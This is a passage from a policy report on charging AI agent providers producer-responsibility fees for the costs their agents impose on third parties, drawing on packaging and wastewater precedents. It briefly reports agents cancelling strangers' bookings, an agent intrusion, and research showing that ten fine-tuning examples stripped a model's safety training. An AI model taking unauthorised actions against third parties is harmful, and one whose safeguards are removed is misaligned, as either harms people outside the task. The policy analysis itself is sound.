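None of this proves that EPR failed to reduce waste, which might have grown even faster without it. Joltreau (2022) tested EPR's effect more directly, using the costs that producers paid for four packaging materials in 25 European countries between 1998 and 2015. Joltreau followed each material in each country over time to see whether packaging waste fell when the cost of complying with EPR rose. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as Germany being richer than Bulgaria.

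Higher costs were associated with less packaging, but Joltreau describes the reduction as "very little". It was statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though a significant effect can still be too small for a waste authority to notice. Joltreau also found no systematic switching by producers from materials with high fees to materials with lower ones.

Producers in almost every country and year in the study's data were already paying something, so the study mainly measures what happens when they pay more. It provides little evidence about what happens when a government introduces EPR. A new scheme might, for example, make companies count their packaging properly, and some might then use less of it whatever the fee. Nicolas Garnier, the director of Amorce, said in a webinar reported by Resource Recycling (2023) that EPR makes producers more aware of their waste,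 but he did not think it prevented any.

CIRCPACK used a cruder method than Joltreau but reached much the same conclusion. It found that fee levels were unrelated to waste prevention and that the volume of packaging tracked national income per person. This finding suits the companies that pay the fees, but Zero Waste Europe, which wants them to pay more, agrees that current fees do not prevent waste. CIRCPACK recommends that governments direct the existing money at specific bottlenecks, such as the shortage of plants that can recycle plastic film, whereas Zero Waste Europe wants an additional fee to pay for reuse and repair.

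The effect is probably weak because the fees are so small. Zero Waste Europe puts them at under 2% of a product's cost in most cases, and sometimes as little as 0.1%. In 2024 the Belgian packaging PRO charged 6.46 cents per kilogram for PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles. At that rate, a producer pays about a tenth of a cent for a 15-gram bottle, or about €97,000 for 100 million bottles. Making each bottle one gram lighter would save the producer roughly €6,500 in fees. It would also save 100 tonnes of plastic, worth €100,000 at an assumed price of €1 per kilogram, so the fee adds little to the producer's existing incentive to use less plastic.

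These studies show that very small charges have very small effects, and larger ones might work better. Zero Waste Europe points out that many countries taxed or banned plastic bags instead of using EPR, and that bags are almost no longer a problem in many of those countries. Where bags were taxed, even a few cents was a large increase because they used to be free.

Zero Waste Europe also makes the more serious accusation that EPR can hinder waste prevention, a problem it calls the "EPR paradox". The more waste there is, the more money a PRO handles, and over the years it acquires contracts, expertise and access to politicians. Deposit systems, in which shoppers pay a little extra for a bottle and get the money back when they return it, recover well over 90% of containers. But they take the most valuable material away from the PRO and leave it with the packaging that is hardest to recycle,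 so the PRO has good reason to lobby against them.

Zero Waste Europe's claim that extended producer responsibility (EPR) has damaged reuse is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. In Finland, refillable containers fell from 80% of the market for beer and soft drinks in 1999 to 4% in 2019. In Germany, which had set minimum quotas for reuse, they fell only from 73% to 54%. Zero Waste Europe accepts that refillables have declined around the world, and that this may have little to do with EPR. The evidence better supports its claim that EPR has failed to protect reuse.

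### Changing product design

Lindhqvist hoped that manufacturers would design better products if they had to pay for them at the end of their life. Thirty years later, there is little evidence that they have. The CPB and PBL review found no empirical research on whether EPR has made products more durable, reusable or repairable.

The best-supported change is that packaging has become lighter. EPR fees usually depend on weight, and plastic bottles and drinks cans in Europe now weigh less than they used to. EPR probably helped, but nobody has worked out by how much, and producers already had a reason to use lighter packaging because it saves them money on materials and transport. Lighter packaging isn't always better for the environment. A company can cut a lot of weight by replacing a refillable glass bottle with a single-use plastic one.

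Kaffine and O'Reilly cite Hosoda (2004), who gives examples of Japanese producers that redesigned household appliances and packaging in response to EPR. These examples show that EPR can lead producers to redesign their products, but not how common this was or how many of the changes the companies would have made anyway.

Dutch battery fees are a useful test of differentiated fees because they have varied by battery type for years. Lithium batteries are harder to recycle, so their producers pay more. The case studies cite them as an example of the policy working in practice, and the PRO has managed to charge the fees. But from 2016 to 2020 the fee for a small lithium battery was 2 cents, against 1.7 cents for most other kinds, and lithium batteries became much more popular. A difference of 0.3 cents is unlikely to have persuaded a phone manufacturer to use another kind.

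The OECD's *Modulated fees for Extended Producer Responsibility schemes* (2021) finds that the fees in collective schemes are typically simple and give producers only a weak incentive to improve their designs. France also penalises some designs, but one critic quoted by Resource Recycling said that 93% of the penalties concerned paper, when plastic was the bigger design problem. She suggested that a producer responsibility organisation run by the industry would prefer to avoid penalties. Fee modulation may still have potential, since participants in a laboratory experiment, *Testing eco-modulation policy incentives*, chose greener designs when the fees favoured them.

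EU law also caps the fees at the cost of providing waste services efficiently, so even a very badly designed product can attract only a modest charge. According to Zero Waste Europe, a task force of electronics producers and PROs concluded that fees under this cap could not noticeably change what producers or consumers do. The cap protects producers from overcharging, but it also means that governments are relying on one small fee both to cover the costs and to improve the product.

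### Why cause is hard to establish

Governments rarely introduce EPR on its own, so its effect is hard to isolate. The EU directive on scrapped cars made producers responsible for them, set recycling targets and banned most uses of lead, mercury and two other toxic metals in new cars. Cars built afterwards contain less mercury, but the ban is a far more likely reason than the recycling fee. Similarly, if a government introduces producer fees for packaging, a deposit on bottles and a tax on landfill within a few years, the recycling statistics show only their combined effect.

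Researchers need a baseline to estimate what a scheme has achieved, as they do when they estimate what agents cost. Suppose a country's recycling rate rises from 40% to 60% in the ten years after it introduces a scheme, while the rate in a similar country with no scheme rises from 40% to 52% over the same period. The better estimate of the scheme's effect is then 8 points, rather than the full 20.

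Similar countries are hard to find for comparison, because places that adopt recycling policies are often places where people were already keen to recycle. Kaffine and O'Reilly, citing Batson and Eggert (2012), report that American states with bottle deposits recycled about 70% of containers and states without them about 30%. Batson and Eggert themselves warned that this comparison could exaggerate the effect of the deposits, since people in the deposit states may already have been keener to recycle.

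Local policies also make the effect of EPR harder to isolate. Some Dutch municipalities charge households by how much unsorted rubbish they throw away, and others charge a fixed amount. In 2017 the first group collected 27.5 kg of plastic, metal and drinks packaging per person and the second about 16.8 kg, according to the CPB and PBL review, although both were under the same national EPR rules. The households may have differed in other ways too, but a study that ignored local charges could easily credit EPR with collection that the charges produced, or blame it for low collection where the charge was fixed.

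Comparing a country with its own past is no easier, because many governments only began collecting reliable data when they introduced EPR. Where older figures exist, they sometimes cast doubt on a scheme's effect. Battery collection in the Netherlands was already rising before new rules took effect in 2008, and it kept rising slowly afterwards. The CPB and PBL case studies suggest that producers may have been preparing for the rules, or that the rules may have made no difference. The country had also had a national scheme since 1995, so comparing the years before and after 2008 does not show the effect of introducing one.

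The Dutch car industry set up a voluntary system for scrapped cars in 1995, and by 1999 it was recovering more than 85% of a car's weight, a level that Dutch law did not require until 2003. The system was probably a good one, and the EU took it as a model, but scrapped cars are an unusually valuable kind of waste. They are full of steel, aluminium and copper, which somebody would have bought even without the system.

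### What a designer can expect

A similar scheme for AI agents would probably raise money, but a government that set one up should expect an argument about how much agent providers should pay. Booking sites would want to recover everything they spent on dealing with agents, and providers would offer a standard amount based on what an efficient site ought to spend, much as Amorce and Citeo disagree about packaging. It would be easier to settle this in the rules than after the first invoices arrive.

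The scheme should also get more of whatever it pays for. If it pays sites to restore reservations that agents have wrongly cancelled, they will probably restore more of them. But if it pays only when a site can identify the agent, it will repeat the mistake of paying only for waste in the right container. Sites would have to cover the cost of damage by agents they couldn't identify, and the fund would save money if sites stopped trying to identify them.

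The designer should not count on a fee as small as those for packaging to reduce the number of harmful actions. A fee might work better for agents than for packaging, for two reasons. Agents' downstream costs could be large compared with the price of a task, so a fee that reflected them would be hard to ignore. A provider can also update the software of all its agents within days, whereas a drinks company may have to rebuild a bottling line. Nobody has tested either idea. If a safeguard is important enough that every agent should have it, such as a check before cancelling another person's reservation, requiring it by law would be safer than hoping that a fee will encourage it.

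A fund that receives money for every agent error could also come to depend on the problem it is supposed to solve. It would have little reason to prevent errors, and after ten years it might have a large staff and many allies in government. The regulator could reduce this risk by judging the fund on how many errors still occur, as well as how many it has paid to correct.

Designers of a scheme for AI agents can avoid the evidence gap that has made EPR for waste so hard to judge. Before charging fees, the government could spend a year recording what agents cost a sample of booking sites, shops and public offices. It could then start the scheme in a few randomly chosen regions and extend it to the rest two years later. If costs fell faster in the first regions than in the others, the scheme would probably be the cause.

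## Deciding which costs suit a producer fee

A producer fee works best when the losses that AI agents cause third parties are small, frequent and hard to trace, while liability works best when one party has suffered a large loss and knows who caused it. The reasons come from an older debate in law and economics about whether to make people pay after an accident or regulate them beforehand.

### Liability or action in advance

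Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that bear on this choice, one of which is who knows more about the risk. A company usually knows more about its own product than a regulator, so it can choose better precautions, and liability gives it a reason to take them. For example, the provider of a booking agent may be able to see how often the agent cancels the wrong reservation. But a regulator may know more about dangers that only show up across many companies, such as a weakness that several agents share.

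Whether a cost suits a producer fee also depends on whether the company could pay it if sued. A firm with assets of €1 million has no more to lose from a €10 million accident than from a €1 million one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger accident.

Victims may also never sue, because the harm is small or they can't tell who caused it. If successful claims cover only a tenth of the harm a company does, it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent that harm.

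The last consideration is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only when something goes wrong and somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year.

Knowledge and administrative cost tend to favour liability, while the other two considerations favour acting in advance. Shavell concludes that the law's choices between liability and regulation are broadly sensible. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that neither approach reduces risk by the right amount when the regulator knows too little about the risk and some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay in full. Using both is then generally better than relying on one.

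Shavell was considering safety rules. Like a safety rule, a fee is imposed in advance and doesn't depend on anyone suing. The fund also collects the money while the company still has some. To set a fee, a regulator needs to know roughly how much agents cost third parties in total, which may be easier to find out than which safeguards would prevent those costs. But a fee cannot forbid an agent to cancel a stranger's booking, as a safety rule can.

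### A sorting rule

These considerations suggest a simple rule for sorting costs:

1. If the victim can identify a responsible party that is able to pay, and would probably recover more than the claim costs, rely on liability.
2. If victims would not sue, but the losses recur regularly enough for a regulator to estimate the total, charge a fee.
3. If the loss is rare and could exceed everything the responsible firm owns, rely on safety rules and on money set aside in advance, such as insurance.

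To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that agents cost each of 200,000 websites $40 a year, and that bringing a claim costs $300. Even a website certain to win would lose $260 by suing, so nobody would sue and $8 million a year would go unpaid. If all the websites sued, they would spend $60 million to recover that $8 million. A fee could raise the same amount far more cheaply. If agents carried out four billion tasks a year, 0.2 cents per task would be enough, not counting the fund's running costs.

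The websites could join in a single lawsuit, which might be worthwhile if it cost well under $8 million. But they would have to show which providers' agents had caused which losses, and do so again for the following year's losses.

Now suppose that a provider's agent breaks into a company's systems, the clean-up costs $2 million, and the records show whose agent it was. If suing costs $200,000 and has a 70% chance of success, the company would recover $1.4 million on average, so it has good reason to sue. Paying for the clean-up out of the $8 million fund would use up a quarter of the year's money. If the provider had 5% of the market and paid 5% of the fees, it would also bear only $100,000 of the clean-up cost, and its competitors would bear the rest.

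Neither a producer fee nor liability suits a rare disaster. A $50 billion loss with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has an average cost of $50 million a year. A fund that collected that amount annually would have $500 million after ten years, or 1% of the loss. A liable firm with $500 million in assets couldn't pay more than that either.

Applied to the costs that agents already cause, and to possible disasters, the rule gives these results:

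| Cost | Suggested approach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server load from agents | A fee, or a price set by the website | Small, regular losses at many sites |
| Checking automated submissions | A fee | Regular work, and the recipient rarely knows which software was involved |
| Intrusions and their clean-up | Liability | Large, irregular losses that investigators can sometimes trace |
| Small mistakes in orders and bookings | A fee | Each loss is worth less than a claim |
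| Large mistaken transactions | Liability | An account often leads to the operator |
| Rare disasters | Safety rules and financial cover | Too large for one firm and too rare for an average fee |

For submissions, agent providers should pay only for the share that comes from agents, not for text that people paste from chatbots.

The rule also leaves some losses without a remedy. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company advised users to replace their access tokens. The five minutes this takes a user isn't worth a lawsuit, and intrusions are too irregular for a fee based on average losses. But all these small losses had the same cause, so a law could let a regulator bring one claim for everyone affected.

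The same provider can face both a fee and liability, a combination that Shavell's model would support. The fund would need a rule against compensating websites for losses they had already recovered in court.

### How far the comparison with waste holds

The case for producer responsibility is in one respect stronger for agents than for packaging. A drinks company doesn't see what happens to a bottle after selling it, whereas a provider that runs agents on its own servers can often watch for failures and quickly correct them. Not every provider can do this. The user in the gym case ran OpenClaw himself, and an open-source project may be unable to see what its software does or make anyone install an update. Some business customers may also refuse to let a provider examine their records.

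The comparison is weaker in other respects, because almost every bottle eventually needs collecting, however carefully its owner used it, whereas an agent's downstream cost depends largely on what the user asks for. Most tasks probably leave no cost. There is still a case for charging the provider when a user is careless, because the provider decides which requests its agent will refuse and what it checks before acting, and so has some control over what careless users can do. A user who deliberately causes serious harm should remain liable.

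Costs also vary far more between tasks than between bottles. Suppose 999 tasks in every 1,000 cost third parties nothing and the other one costs them $10. A fee of one cent per task would raise the right amount, but it would overcharge 999 tasks by a cent each and undercharge the other by $9.99. This matters less if the fund only has to cover a large number of small losses, because the yearly total will vary much less than the individual losses do. Leaving intrusions to liability removes the cases that would shift the average most.

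Packaging schemes can charge by weight, which is easy to measure and somewhat related to the cost of collection. Agents have no such natural unit, since a task could be one search or a week's work. Providers often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. But a fee per token would penalise an agent for checking whose booking it is cancelling, because the check would probably use more tokens. Faivre and Cen warn that a poor proxy for harm can leave harmful activity taxed too little and useful activity taxed too much. It might be better to start by counting actions that change another party's system, such as bookings, orders and submissions. That count would miss the cost of agents that only read pages, which would need a separate charge.

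A producer responsibility organisation (PRO) can hire a contractor to collect bottles, but usually only the booking site can restore a cancelled reservation. The fund would therefore mostly reimburse victims for their own work, and some might exaggerate their claims. Standard payments, with occasional audits, would make exaggeration harder.

### A licence to harm and a burden on useful agents

A fee could become a licence to harm. Faivre and Cen note that a company may pay a tax and carry on for as long as the activity remains profitable. They consider this both a strength and a weakness, since a tax is milder than a ban.

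A government would probably want to put a price on server load, since there is no need to stop agents from visiting websites if their providers cover the cost. Cancelling a stranger's reservation is different, because the stranger never agreed to give it up at any price. The law should forbid that and penalise providers that repeatedly allow it. Paying the fee should be no defence in court. Some victims' losses will be too small to sue over, so a regulator would have to enforce the ban.

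A fee would also burden useful agents, including the many that never harm anyone. A charge of 0.2 cents would hardly affect a task worth €3 to the user, but a charge of €1 would stop any task that gained the user and provider less than €1 combined. Charging more for actions that tend to cause trouble, and little or nothing for harmless ones, would reduce this burden. Having no fee can burden useful agents too, because if websites have to absorb the costs themselves, some will block every agent they can detect, including the careful ones.

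Compensation could also make website operators careless. A booking site that recovers every loss has less reason to repair software that lets one customer cancel another's place. The fund could pay only part of a standard amount, so that a site with unusually high losses would bear most of the excess.

### Drug residues in wastewater

Most producer responsibility schemes deal with discarded products. The EU's Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive of 2024 is a closer precedent for agents, because it charges producers for pollution from the ordinary use of their products. Medicines pass through the body and cosmetics wash off in the shower. Both leave traces, known as micropollutants, that conventional sewage treatment does not fully remove.

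The directive requires large treatment plants to add a further stage, quaternary treatment, by 2045. Some smaller places will need it too. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, producers of medicines and cosmetics must cover at least 80% of the cost, and member states have until the end of 2028 to make sure they do. Each producer contributes through a PRO, based on the quantity of the substances it sells and how hazardous they are in wastewater, so nobody has to trace a residue to a particular patient or packet of pills.

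The EU's Urban Wastewater Treatment Directive (UWWTD) exempts substances that biodegrade rapidly in wastewater or leave no micropollutants, as well as producers whose products contain less than a tonne of the relevant substances a year. Despite these exemptions, DLA Piper's *Legal challenge to the UWWTD's new extended producer responsibility regime in referral* (2026) criticises the lack of any exemption for products that leave little pollution. The European Commission has until the end of 2027 to write detailed criteria for exempting individual products. International Environmental Technology's *EU wastewater exemption plan puts micropollutant evidence in the spotlight* (2026) notes that producers will need good evidence to qualify, and that exemptions could leave fewer companies to fund the treatment. Similarly, a provider that wanted an exemption for an AI agent would have to prove that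 the agent was safe.

The main dispute is over why these two industries should pay for so much of the treatment. The Commission's impact assessment attributed 26% of the micropollution to cosmetics. Cosmetics Europe's *Advocate General rejects targeting of pharmaceuticals and cosmetics sectors as sole funders* (2026) puts the share at 1–2%, which would make the Commission's figure at least 13 times too high. Cosmetics Europe says the Commission wrongly included permethrin, an insecticide that cosmetics don't contain, and attributed common dietary fats to cosmetics alone. The group represents companies that would pay, but its claims are specific enough for others to check.

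Opponents have challenged the rule in several courts. The EU's General Court dismissed sixteen industry cases in February 2026 because the rule did not affect the companies and associations individually, as McCann FitzGerald's *Is the polluter paying?* explains. It did not decide whether the rule was valid. The industries appealed, and in May an Irish court referred a question about the rule's validity to the EU's Court of Justice. In June the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the directive by 294 votes to 245. The non-binding resolution called for temporarily suspending the producers' obligations, largely out of concern about medicine shortages, according to Water News Europe's *European Parliament votes for suspension of Extended Producer Responsibility*.

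Poland has brought the most serious challenge. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice to annul the 80% rule and the list of products it covers. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, reports that she found serious deficiencies in the calculation of toxicity and too little assessment of other possible sources of pollution. Her opinion does not bind the court, which does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the directive remains in force. Meanwhile, water companies have to plan expensive building work without knowing whether producers will pay their share.

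The errors that EFPIA lists concern the evidence for choosing these two industries, not the idea of charging producers for pollution caused by the use of their products. A fee on agents could face the same complaint if it included costs caused by crawlers or spam software. A government would need to measure the agents' share of the costs before setting the fee, and publish its method so that providers could challenge mistakes before the dispute reached court.

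### Litter

The EU's Single-Use Plastics Directive of 2019 makes producers help pay for clearing up litter from products such as takeaway food containers, drinks cups, wet wipes and cigarettes with plastic filters. Producers have to contribute even though they don't drop the litter themselves and most customers use a bin. EU law therefore already accepts that a producer can owe a fee for costs that depend on how people behave.

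Litter also shows that a scheme can work with an imperfect unit. Germany charges producers by weight, and its first rates were about €9 per kilogram for tobacco filters but less than 20 cents per kilogram for takeaway food containers. A kilogram of cigarette ends contains thousands of pieces of litter, so weight alone would badly understate the cost of picking them up. A fee for agents could likewise use a simple count of actions, with a higher rate for types of action that cost third parties more.

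The litter rules are a less useful guide to who should receive the money, because they cover only clean-up by public authorities and their contractors. A café owner who sweeps up other people's cups gets nothing. If a government copied this rule for agents, courts and public offices could receive payments, but private websites would still bear their own costs.

### An AI Superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests making AI developers and large companies that adopt AI repay the public for costs after they arise. The proposal is based on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act, which makes companies with very large greenhouse gas emissions over about twenty years pay a share of the state's climate costs, without proof of fault. If cyberattacks increased and investigators could trace a meaningful part of the increase to advances in AI, the developers of the models would pay part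 of the public cost of recovering from the attacks. Frazier would also charge companies for unemployment caused by rapid adoption of AI, which is not the kind of downstream cost a fee on agents should cover.

A superfund could recover large, unforeseen public costs that no fee had covered, but dividing those costs among developers would be difficult. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, whereas one developer's agents may be much more harmful than another's. Frazier accepts that fair and accurate apportionment is "a big if", but thinks it may be easier than it looks because a few developers dominate the market. However, if a developer had 40% of the users and caused 10% of the harm, dividing the costs by market share would charge it four times its share of the harm.

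Frazier also expected companies to challenge Vermont's law, partly because it charges them for conduct that was legal at the time. New York adopted a similar law in December 2024, and the federal government sued both states in May 2025. An AI version could avoid some of these legal challenges by applying only to future conduct. The money would still go to the state, and a private website would receive some only if the law provided for it.

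### Taxes on AI

Faivre and Cen examine several taxes, including excise duties on data centre electricity, consumption taxes on AI services and taxes on unusually high profits. None of these taxes directly measures downstream costs. An agent may use as much electricity to cancel the wrong booking as the right one, and a profitable provider may have very careful agents.

A consumption tax comes closest because it rises with use. Faivre and Cen think such a tax is most natural when harm also rises with use and customers can choose less harmful alternatives. But a tax that covers only services bought from outside providers would miss AI that a company runs for itself, such as the internal OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

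Taxes do have practical advantages. Governments already have offices to collect them, and companies have accountants who know how to pay them. In the United States, the Senate can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other laws in practice need 60 votes. If the law reserved the revenue for websites and public offices that deal with agents, the tax would be very similar to a producer fee. An ordinary tax may be better for funding a regulator, whose work benefits everyone. Faivre and Cen compare this with the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation in the US.

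### Tradable permits

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes that a regulator limit the total computation AI companies use and distribute allowances that the companies can buy and sell. The system is meant to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete, rather than protect third parties from agents.

One way to distribute allowances is to multiply each company's past use by a number below one. If that number is 0.9, a company that used 1,000 units would receive allowances for 900 and have to cut its use or buy 100 more from another company. Another way is to set an efficiency standard and give allowances according to output, so that companies that beat the standard have some left to sell.

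Tradable permits work for greenhouse gases because it makes little difference to the climate which company emits them. The harm from agents depends heavily on where they act, so total visits could stay under a cap while thousands of them overwhelmed one small library. A cap on computation could even make agents less careful, because safety checks use computation too. A regulator could instead issue permits for wrongful cancellations, but it would have to count the cancellations first, and it would be odd to let companies trade the right to make them.

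Bornstein and Bedi also describe a refundable deposit, which a company would get back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. A deposit suits intrusions better than it suits small, regular costs, because some money would be available if something went wrong. The regulator would have to look for incidents itself, since a company that reported its own could lose its deposit.

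### Payment charged by the website

Website operators can also charge agents directly. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system for crawlers that lets operators set a price per request and refuse any crawler that doesn't pay. An operator who knows the site's costs can set a suitable price without waiting for a regulator to estimate them. If a visit costs the site 0.1 cents and is worth 2 cents to the user, both can gain from a price in between.

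Charging works well for server load, provided the website can recognise agents and turn away those that don't pay. An agent controlling an ordinary browser may get in free without being recognised. A site with no close competitor could also charge far more than agents cost it. A small site may need visitors too badly to charge. Public offices often have to accept applications whether or not anyone pays.

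An entrance charge also does little about agents' mistakes. A gym might earn a few cents when an agent visits its booking page, but the person whose place the agent cancels would receive none of it. A government could let websites charge for ordinary visits and use a producer fee to cover the remaining costs. If a website claimed money from the fund, the fund would deduct from its payout whatever agents had already paid the website towards the same costs.

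## Deciding who registers, who collects and who is paid

Under most extended producer responsibility (EPR) laws, the producer is the company that first puts a product on the national market, even if another company made it. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)677* (2022), a proposal for new packaging rules, applied the word to any manufacturer, importer or distributor that first makes packaging available in a member state under its own name or trademark, including through distance selling. A German company that posts its own brand of soap to French customers would therefore be a producer in France as well.

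Oregon's packaging law has more detailed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon described in *National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors v. Feldon* (2026), a ruling on the law's constitutionality. For goods sold in shops, the producer is the manufacturer if it sells under its own brand. If someone other than the brand owner makes the item, the producer is the company licensed to use the brand. If neither rule fits, the producer is the first company to import the item into the United States for sale in Oregon. For goods sent to a customer's home, the company that packs the box is responsible for the box. A branded gadget mailed from Idaho to Portland can therefore have two producers, one for the outer box and one for the packaging inside it.

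An online marketplace that packs parcels is the producer of those parcels, but one that only connects buyers with sellers probably isn't. Oregon exempts charities, public bodies, companies with revenue under $5 million and companies that sell less than a tonne of covered products a year. The exemptions reduce paperwork, but other companies may have to pay for the exempt organisations' waste, and neither the regulator nor the producer responsibility organisation (PRO) has worked out how much that would be.

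Under these rules, the company held responsible sometimes has little control over the product. R.J. Schinner, a distributor, had interns take apart a case of each item it sold and weigh the cardboard, plastic sleeves and cups. It made a gross profit of about $1.2 million on about $5.2 million of sales in Oregon in 2024, and it received a bill for roughly $884,000. A distributor can look for other suppliers, but it doesn't design the cups.

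### Which company should pay for an agent

The main candidates for the producer of an AI agent are the developer, the system provider, the deployer and the platform (an app store, marketplace or cloud service through which other firms sell or run agents).

| Candidate | Number of firms | Knowledge of use | Control of design | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Few | Good for models it hosts, poor for models others download | Controls the model, but not the tools connected to it | Easy, except for free downloads |
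| System provider | Many | Good if the agent runs on its servers | Controls tools, permissions and checks | Fairly easy if it has paying customers |
| Platform | Few | Knows the sellers, and sometimes the volume of use | Little, though it can refuse a product | Easy, since it often handles payments |
| Deployer | Very many | Knows best what the agent is for | Chooses the tasks and some settings | Expensive |

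The number of firms matters because every account costs money to run. If there were 20 developers, 2,000 system providers and 500,000 deployers, and each account cost $100 a year, administration would cost $2,000 for developers, $200,000 for system providers and $50 million for deployers. A fund meant to pay out $8 million a year couldn't afford to collect from deployers.

Two booking agents built on the same model can behave very differently if only one checks whose reservation it is about to cancel, and the system provider decides whether to include that check. The model's own behaviour also matters a good deal, and developers would be the cheapest to charge. They could pass the fee on and charge careless system providers more, but they would first have to find out what those providers' agents were doing.

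The system provider is therefore the best default, roughly equivalent to the brand owner of a package. The law needs a fallback for cases where there is no such firm, like the one in Oregon's law. The company that charges to host the model could pay instead, or, if there is no host, the organisation that runs the model on its own machines. In the gym case, OpenClaw was a free open-source project, so Anthropic would have paid the fee, assuming the man was using Claude through Anthropic's paid service. Anthropic could count the agent's calls to outside tools, though it might not know which of them changed someone else's booking.

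Only one company should pay for each action an agent takes. Harbor Foods, a distributor that sells in Oregon, believed that it and another company had both reported the same packaging, and the two eventually settled privately. Such disputes would be much more common with agents if the developer, the provider and the platform all had to report the same booking.

### Open weights, fine-tuning and teams of agents

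The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer may earn nothing from this and may not know who is using it. If a hotel chain downloads such a model, connects it to a browser and has it make bookings with suppliers, nobody has sold an agent, so a fee based on sales would not apply. The chain is both system provider and deployer, because it built the agent and uses it. The fee should therefore apply to agents that a company builds for its own use as well as to those it sells. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company can count as the provider of a system that it develops for itself.

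Finding these companies would be difficult. A cloud service may not know what its customers run on the computers they rent, and some companies would run agents on their own machines. The regulator would have to rely on companies to declare their agents, and audit those most likely to have them. It could exempt small users, because the charge would bring in little money. At 0.2 cents per action, a firm whose agents placed 50,000 orders a year would owe $100, which would only just cover the cost of running its account. The regulator could also exempt the maintainers of a free project like OpenClaw, but a company that sold a hosted version of it should pay.

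Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, does not affect who pays if a system provider sells the finished agent. It does matter under the fallback rule, and if the fee depends on how safe the model is. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

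That threshold would work poorly for agents, because a small amount of training can remove a safeguard. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A better rule would make any company that changes a model and then offers or uses it responsible for the changed version. The original developer would keep its obligations for the version it released.

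Agents from different companies may also work on one task. One company's travel-planning agent might pass the hotel search to a second company's agent, which might pass the booking to a third. If all three reported the booking, it would incur three fees. The simplest rule is to charge only the provider whose agent sends the final request to the outside party. That provider could then recover a share from the others by contract. Messages between the agents would be free, since the companies have agreed to deal with one another.

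This rule sometimes charges the wrong company. The booking agent may only have carried out a bad decision that the travel agent made. Larger firms might also send their requests through tiny companies that are exempt from the fee. The law could prevent this by ending the exemption for any company that mainly acts for larger ones.

### Foreign sellers and free riders

Online shopping has made free riding easier because people can buy directly from sellers abroad. The OECD working paper *Extended Producer Responsibility (EPR) and the Impact of Online Sales* finds that these sellers often have no legal entity in the buyer's country and have not registered with its EPR schemes. The authorities have no local office to inspect or assets to seize. An agent provider could be even harder to reach, because it doesn't need to send anything through customs.

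One remedy is to make a foreign producer appoint an authorised representative, a local person or company that takes on its legal duties. This gives the regulator someone to contact, but a small seller may need a representative in every country it sells to. The European Parliament's *Suspending the application of the rules on extended producer responsibility for batteries* (2025) summarises a Commission proposal to suspend the requirement for batteries and packaging. The Commission also plans a digital one-stop shop for extended producer responsibility (EPR) registration, according to Linklaters' *European Commission consults on the Circular Economy Act*.

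The EU's value added tax on digital services offers a precedent. A software company outside the EU can register in one member state, report its sales to consumers across the EU and make a single payment, which the tax authorities divide. Agent providers could report their agents' actions in the same way.

Governments have also placed duties on marketplaces, which are fewer and easier to find than their sellers. Since 2022 Germany has required online marketplaces to block sellers that have not joined its packaging register, and France has made marketplaces meet the obligations of sellers that can't show a registration number. An app store could likewise refuse to list an agent whose provider had no registration number, and a payment company could refuse to process its subscriptions. Neither check would stop someone from downloading a free agent from a foreign website.

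Penalties have to be large enough to make registration worthwhile. Reloop's *Reforming EPR through the Circular Economy Act* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for reuse and recycling, argues that free riding becomes a rational business choice when the penalty doesn't clearly exceed the savings. For instance, if a company saves €10,000 a year by not registering and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a penalty below €100,000 leaves it better off on average.

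Oregon can fine a producer up to $25,000 a day, although the base penalties for failing to register or pay range from $375 to $3,000 a day. The producer responsibility organization reports companies that don't comply, and the state warns them before it starts formal proceedings. Resource Recycling reports that the regulator issued its first list of noncompliant producers around April 2026. By the trial in July, it had not started formal proceedings against any of them.

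### Recognising an agent on the web

Registration shows who sells agents, but a website's operator also needs to know when one of those agents has visited. A signed request is much harder to fake than the name a program gives, because only the holder of a secret key can produce its cryptographic signature.

The provider creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. When its agent contacts a website, it uses the secret key to sign parts of the request, including the site's name and the signature's expiry time. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. Nobody can sign a new request without the secret key, and a copied request won't work on a different site or after the signature expires.

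The technology is available now. The underlying standard, HTTP Message Signatures, dates from 2024, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. Cloudflare helped develop Web Bot Auth, a version for bots and agents, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, also took up the subject in 2025. A regulator could link each published key to a registration number, so that a site could immediately see whether the agent's provider was paying the fee.

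A valid signature proves who sent a request but not that the request was proper. If OpenClaw had signed the request that cancelled the stranger's place, the gym would have known which software sent it but not who was running that software. The provider, if there is one, would need to keep records linking the request to an account, and a court or regulator would need the right to see them. Users of open-source agents could create their own keys but would have little reason to.

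The larger problem is that signing is voluntary, and an unsigned agent in an ordinary browser may pass for a person. If a provider paid only for signed requests, it could cut its bill by not signing. Suppose agents take 100 million actions a year but sign only 60 million of them. A fee of 0.2 cents per signed action would raise $120,000 instead of $200,000, and the fund would have to charge honest providers 0.33 cents per action to make up the difference. The fee should therefore be based on the provider's own records, checked against signatures and sampling by websites. Websites could also encourage signing by giving signed agents faster access.

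### Who controls the organisation that collects

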